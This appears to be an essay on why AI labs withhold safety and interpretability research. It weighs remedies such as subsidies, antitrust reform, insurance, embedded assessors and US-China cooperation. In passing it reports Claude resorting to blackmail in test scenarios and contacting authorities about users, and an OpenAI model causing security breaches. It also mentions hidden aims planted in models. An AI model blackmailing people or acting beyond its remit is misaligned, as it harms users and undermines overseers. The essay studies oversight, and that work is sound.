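In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several members of staff before they could publish (the article is summarised in *On closed-door AI safety research*). Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. The interpretability team still published Gemma Scope 2 and a frank account of its change of direction later that year. Either the company did not regard such work as strategic, or the papers passed the extra review.

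Anthropic staff describe a more open approach. In late 2023, a senior member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher there said that teams weigh a result's usefulness to others against the effort of writing it up. Both were describing their own employer, but the releases of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with what they said.

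### Findings that make a lab look bad

Fear of embarrassment may be a stronger reason to withhold safety research than competition. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios and, under some instructions, had contacted the authorities about wrongdoing by users. Much of the press coverage treated this as a scandal about Claude in particular. Some critics mistook contacting the authorities for an intended feature, though Anthropic had described it as a concerning extreme. A lab watching this would have learned that publishing such findings can do it more harm than withholding them.

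*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from former and current OpenAI staff, who disagree about how far such worries affect publication. Calvin French-Owen, who had left the company, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. The work he saw dealt mainly with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on existential risk was published, but warned that colleagues less willing to ignore objections might have a harder time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

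These statements may all be true, because they concern different kinds of work and different people. A former policy researcher there claimed, more specifically, that it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, improved its training, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The report was an unflattering admission that other labs could learn from, though OpenAI had already dealt with the problem by then.

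OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems that outsiders find before they are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this is among the company's seven principles for outside assessors. Software companies have long asked for the same thing, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. But a hidden aim in a model may take far longer to fix than a software bug, and some problems have no known fix. If labs publish only what they have solved, other developers will hear last about the problems that are hardest to fix.

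Google DeepMind published an embarrassing result when it reported that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly, but the result reflected badly on a research method rather than on Gemini. Labs may find it easier to admit disappointing results about a research tool than about a product.

### How often AI companies publish

The available counts cover all AI research, not safety research specifically. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a Chinese news article by 许 (2026), describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues. They looked at all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025, and counted papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077 such papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More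 than half the companies had none. Together the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations to those papers, and OpenAI, the most cited, received almost 40%. Yet only 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where labs now publish much of their interpretability research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that the place of publication matters less than whether a company discloses enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

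To explain why AI companies withhold research, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasts them with pharmaceutical companies, which can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. AI companies usually get little in return for disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites Google's 2017 transformer paper as a warning. Almost every large language model now uses that design, and although Google patented parts of it, nobody pays Google for it. Such wide, free use would be ideal for a safety tool, and the lab that discovered it would lose little. But a cautious manager will hold back many harmless papers to avoid releasing the next transformer.

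### Interpretability for sale

Developers can also buy interpretability tools and services from specialist companies. Goodfire, the best known, does not train its own frontier models. It uses interpretability to examine and adjust other organisations' models, including some for genomics and materials science. According to the technology podcast Latent Space, its products include lightweight probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check each token as a model produces it.

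On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire researchers would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups in a pilot programme, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's staff will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on.

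The other groups' terms are aimed more at informing the public. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It may use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for both OpenAI and the public after a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

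Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, but is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. The programme as a whole disappointed some safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it appears to give outside researchers much more restricted access than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them. Still, Goodfire's arrangement may be the most significant of the four for the spread of tools, because it lets one company use its methods on another company's frontier models, an opportunity few outsiders have had.

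A lab may want to be the only one with safe models, but a company that specializes in selling interpretability tools wants as many customers as possible. It can also pay for research that no single lab would fund. If a tool costs 100 to develop and is worth 30 to each of ten labs, none of them would build it alone. A specialist that charged each lab 12 would take in 120, cover its costs, and leave every lab better off. Selling the tool to all ten is a market solution to the underinvestment in Varian's model.

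But the price excludes some developers. A careless lab that values the tool at 5 will not pay 12, even if supplying it would cost the seller almost nothing. The seller could charge that lab less, but the others would want the same discount.

Selling also changes what becomes public. A company that earns its money from its methods has reason to keep the best of them secret, and its clients will want their models' faults kept confidential. But it also has to show potential customers that its methods work, and published research is good advertising. Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for Llama for free, and its researchers have published their work on neurons. In September 2026 Ai2, an American non-profit institute that releases its training data and code along with its models, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted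 fixes. Anyone can check that work because every part of the model is public. With a closed model, outsiders will see only what the client and the supplier agree to release.

A lab could cut off its competitors' supply of interpretability tools by buying the company that makes them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz passes on a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable by other means. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have gained control of methods that its competitors might otherwise have bought.

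Anthropic currently backs Goodfire, and OpenAI hosts it. Goodfire therefore has an unusual opportunity to carry lessons between the two rivals, but both have a reason to restrict what its staff may repeat. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. How much Goodfire publishes about OpenAI's models under those rules, and whether it includes methods that other developers can run, will be early evidence of how well commercial supply and open sharing can coexist.

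## Laws, funding and agreements that could spread safety tools

Governments can change labs' incentives, and labs can change some of these incentives themselves by agreement. No single measure is enough, because a safety tool can fail to spread for several reasons. The research may go unfunded, or the lab that succeeds may keep the result to itself. Other developers may ignore a tool that anyone can use, and a government may not want a rival country's developers to have it.

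### Paying for discovery

In the earlier example of three labs that each value success at 10, a lab acting in its own interest stops at an effort of 2.30, although 3.40 would be best for the group. A government could close that gap by paying part of the bill. If it pays a share *s* of each unit of effort, the lab keeps working until

10e^(−*x*) = 1 − *s*

A subsidy of two-thirds raises the lab's effort to 3.40. If people outside the industry have a further 970 at stake, the ideal effort is 6.91, and the government would have to pay 99% of the cost to reach it, in practice funding the research itself. It would spend about 6.8 to raise the chance of success from 90% to 99.9%, which is worth about 96 to the people outside the industry.

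The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, describes how the US government could fund interpretability research. The National Science and Technology Council would name interpretability a strategic priority in the government's AI research plan, and the White House budget office would tell agencies to budget for it. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military's research agency, would then ask Congress for the money, which they could spend on grants, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard if somebody develops one. The memo also suggests tax credits for companies that do interpretability research or use interpretable AI.

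Unlike grants, which pay for effort, prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success, so they need a clear test of it. According to the memo, though, standard measures of interpretability may be premature. One option is to offer a prize for a tool that finds all of 300 hidden aims planted in models by independent researchers. Success would be easy to judge, but contestants might build tools that work only on planted aims.

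In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a March 2025 submission to the US government, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers also lack access to models. At the time, researchers studying how models reason were concentrating on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had stronger reasoning models but didn't let outsiders see their internals. Bau and colleagues asked for dedicated computing power, a working group on interpretability standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and steady funding for projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that already runs open-weight models for researchers.

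They want closed models to be available in a similar way. The owner would keep the weights, and researchers would send their code to run beside the model. The owner could monitor them and limit how much data they downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to copy it. But a rival could learn a lot from activations without copying the weights, so labs might still refuse.

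Both proposals present interpretability as a source of American advantage. That may persuade Congress, but a government that pays for a national lead may be reluctant to let foreign developers share the results. Neither proposal makes publication a condition of funding. A grant could easily include that condition, whereas a company could claim a tax credit for research it then kept secret. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, and two co-authors helped to found Goodfire and Transluce, so they have a stake in what their submission recommends.

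Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned away from trying to explain models fully and towards more practical tools. A sceptic might also argue that taxpayers should not fund what the best-informed companies have dropped. But companies also drop research because it would take too long to benefit them, so public funders could do most good by supporting slower work.

Several governments could share the cost. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, as projects in which rival powers pooled money and expertise. Such projects can be slow, however. ITER had fallen nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups were on course to overtake it.

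Interpretability has less need for one giant project. A single government could pay for the computing to train an NLA for a trillion-parameter model, even if it cost several times the earlier estimate of $260,000. Several independent teams are also better suited to uncertain research. A shared computing cluster, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, would suit the field better because many teams could use it to pursue different ideas.

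### Sharing between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, gives the largest American developers a regular way to cooperate on safety. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund and that in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members share information. Few details of the agreement are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share interpretability results under it. Anything that members share only with each other is a club good, so it does not help developers outside the Forum, such as smaller or Chinese ones.

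Labs can also work together directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already available to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

The fear comes from antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

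The table applies Felstead's analysis to things that labs might do in the name of safety. The first row extends it to ordinary publication.

| What labs do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab decides by itself to publish a tool | Very low | It has made no agreement with a competitor |
| Labs exchange safety methods or incident reports | Probably low | A court would weigh benefits against harm |
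| Labs give each other access to unreleased models | Higher | A rival may learn release dates or product plans |
| Labs set a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety work | High | This is price fixing |
| Labs agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers | High | This divides the market |
| Labs agree to stop development when a model fails a test | High | This restricts output |
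| Labs stop because a law requires it | None | They are obeying the law |

Labs can share an interpretability tool at little legal risk, but they take on much more risk if they agree to act on its results. For example, four labs might promise one another not to release any model in which a shared tool detects a hidden aim. The promise would make the tool far more useful, but a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

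Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause work on it, and others would pause work on similar models, until they all had adequate safeguards. Felstead compares the antitrust risk of four versions. The risk is small if each developer decides on its own to pause, and considerable if the developers sign a contract with each other. In the third version, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This could still work like a joint restriction on output, although an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a better argument in court. In the fourth version, the law requires developers to pause, which removes the antitrust risk.

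Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research contracts and lets the partners limit the damages they might owe. If a court put the harm at $100 million, partners protected by the Act would owe that amount instead of the usual $300 million. The Act doesn't cover restrictions on output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
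- Congress could exempt safety information from antitrust law, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025 that would protect exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines for competitors that collaborate. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024. Those presumed that a joint research effort was lawful if at least three independent efforts could take its place, a test that frontier labs might fail. New guidelines could name safety research as a protected activity.
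- A lab could ask the Department of Justice for its view of a particular plan before going ahead.

New guidelines would be quicker than a new law but would give less protection, since private parties could still sue and a later administration could reverse them.

An antitrust exemption could also protect collusion, because labs that wanted to delay an expensive generation of models could call the delay a safety measure. Felstead therefore wants the exemption limited in time and scope. Felstead also thinks most sharing of safety research is probably lawful already, though uncertainty about the law can still deter companies. Antitrust law is hardly an obstacle for a tool that a lab is willing to publish. Reform would matter more for joint work on unreleased models and for agreements to hold back a model that fails a test.

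### Getting developers to use the tools

A developer that refuses a free tool might use it if the law required it to. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report on them. But unless more detailed rules require developers to look inside their models, they could meet the evaluation requirement by testing only outputs.

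A rule could promote interpretability in three ways. It could require a particular tool, but this risks forcing developers to keep using one that researchers have moved on from, as Google DeepMind largely has from sparse autoencoders. It could require developers to show that methods of their choice can find a certain share of planted faults. This leaves room for better tools, though someone has to keep the tests up to date. The mildest option, which Amodei has suggested, is to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. This would still allow a developer to do no interpretability work, as long as it disclosed that.

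Voluntary commitments are easier to obtain. The EU's code of practice, the White House Accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026 are all voluntary, so a developer can legally decline to join them. A company that does join can keep a promise to test its models, or to let outsiders test them, through tests of outputs alone, unless the promise mentions white-box access or evidence from a model's internals.

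Government purchasing could also spread interpretability tools. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose one supplier offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a system it can partly explain for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for unexplained risk and $0.5 million to the second, the second supplier wins with a total of $11.5 million against $12 million. This would give developers a commercial reason to run the tools only if they wanted government contracts.

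The memo says that agencies do not yet have a defined ranking of interpretability efforts. Until they do, the adjustment would be partly guesswork, and suppliers would have reason to claim understanding based on weak evidence.

Any of these rules also needs someone to check compliance. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping an interpretability check, and an auditor has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make complying cheaper than skipping the check. More frequent audits would allow smaller fines. The German seat belt law had little effect until drivers faced a fine, and a duty to use safety tools would probably need a penalty too.

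Bucknall and colleagues discuss "verifiable audits", which let others confirm that reported results are accurate. For interpretability, a developer might have to prove that it ran a certain tool on the same model it later released, and that it reported every alarm. An auditor with white-box access could repeat the check. Without that access, the auditor would need technical proof, perhaps from cryptography or from the hardware that ran the model. Many of these methods are at an early stage, and a developer may refuse access, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. The tool's errors would also affect the audit, so confirming that a developer ran a poor tool properly would not show that its model was safe.

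### Insurance that pays for shared research

Compulsory insurance could make developers use safety tools and jointly fund new ones. But insured companies may take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more and fund safety research. It can also refuse to cover companies that omit a precaution, as some cyber insurers do with those that protect accounts by password alone.

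An AI insurer could require a developer to run a specific interpretability tool before each release. If the law also barred developers from operating without insurance, even careless developers would have to comply.

The same insurer could solve part of the funding problem. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of cover, and each has a 2% yearly chance of an accident that uses all of it. An insurer covering all five would expect to pay out $200 million a year. A new tool that cut every developer's risk by 80% would save the insurer $160 million a year, so research costing $100 million would pay for itself within the first year. An uninsured developer that counted only its own accidents would save $32 million a year, so it might leave the research to others. With a single insurer, the premiums of all five developers pay for the research, and none of them can free ride. Trout describes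 this as forcing the industry into a joint venture that supplies what is essentially a public good.

The arrangement depends on the details of the law. If it required only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of accidents, Trout expects the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and little would change. Trout's preferred law would apply to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover and could not buy it from its own subsidiary.

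Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million in coverage. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and make insurance companies pool the risk if the labs don't. The American nuclear industry has both kinds of institution. Plant operators own a mutual, while American Nuclear Insurers, a separate, investor-owned company, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

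When Trout wrote, insurance for AI companies covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from, and they have sometimes priced new dangers badly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the pandemic's business closures caught them unprepared. An insurer that cannot work out the right premium can still require precautions, but it may choose the wrong ones.

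The limit on cover also weakens the insurer's incentive to fund research. If an accident would cost society $100 billion, the tool in the example would save society $8 billion a year, fifty times what it would save the insurer, so the insurer would turn down some research that was well worth funding to society.

Liability law can affect whether insurers invent safety tools. Under a negligence rule, a company usually pays for harm only if it took less care than is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers every developer may therefore prefer not to invent a better tool, because the tool would raise the industry's standard of care and leave more of its clients liable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the insurer gains from anything that prevents accidents.

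Trout says only that interpretability would "possibly" benefit, and doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not pay for the research. Perhaps the most serious gap is that the law would apply only to frontier developers. If any model above a certain level of capability is dangerous, the law would miss the developers that reach that level some months later. Extending it to them would raise the cost of entering the industry, though Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance.

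### Cooperation between rival states

An American insurance law would not apply to a developer that operates only in China. During the Cold War, the United States similarly could not control how the Soviet Union guarded its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviets the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues take this example from Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, *Keep your enemies safer*.

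Both sides recognised that they would benefit, since an unauthorised explosion could have started a war that neither wanted. The early devices were also simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. A more complicated device that worked only as part of a particular weapon would have been harder to share, because the Americans would have had to explain the weapon as well.

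Some interpretability tools are likewise easy to share because they don't expose the model itself. The Jacobian lens is a short calculation that reveals nothing about Claude's weights, whereas sharing Claude's NLAs would give away most of the model. But unlike a lock on a bomb, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful, a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army or an intelligence service.

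RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear case to warn that American help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that incident reports and rules for managing risk may be safer subjects for engagement than technical work. It adds that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical work would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage and misuse.

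| Area | Capabilities in general | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or hardware | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possible, for example when inspectors visit a data centre | A partner could build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols: written standards and good practice | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | No direct route, but states may bend standards to their interests |
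| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible | Possible, though hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Unlikely directly | Possible if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Likely in fields such as cyber attack | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing |

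They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start, without ruling out the other two. Interpretability is not one of their four areas, but the same questions can be used to compare two ways of cooperating on it. A lab that publishes its interpretability code exposes nothing about its own models, and a foreign developer can inspect the code for sabotage before running it. The remaining concern is how much the method improves capabilities. If researchers from rival countries study a frontier model's internals together, all four risks arise, because the visitors need access to the model.

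Researchers from many countries have endorsed the general idea of sharing some safety work with rivals. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. It lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as likely areas. It draws partly on Bucknall and colleagues, although they judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas.

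The participants met again in Singapore in May 2026, this time from 13 countries, and kept the same list. They made an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover much interpretability work on closed models. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to use them. Their agreement is evidence of what experts in China, the United States and elsewhere think they could share. But those who signed up in 2025 did so as individuals and did not commit their governments or employers.

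Official cooperation can also break down after it has begun. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, official contact on the subject has since broken down because of strategic competition, leaving non-governmental experts to continue the discussions. They met at the centre in July 2026.

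Scientific contact between the United States and China has been more durable. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Sharing tools through publication requires less contact than collaboration does. Chinese developers can already download Anthropic's code for NLAs and the Jacobian lens, and they would keep their copies if relations between the two governments later worsened.
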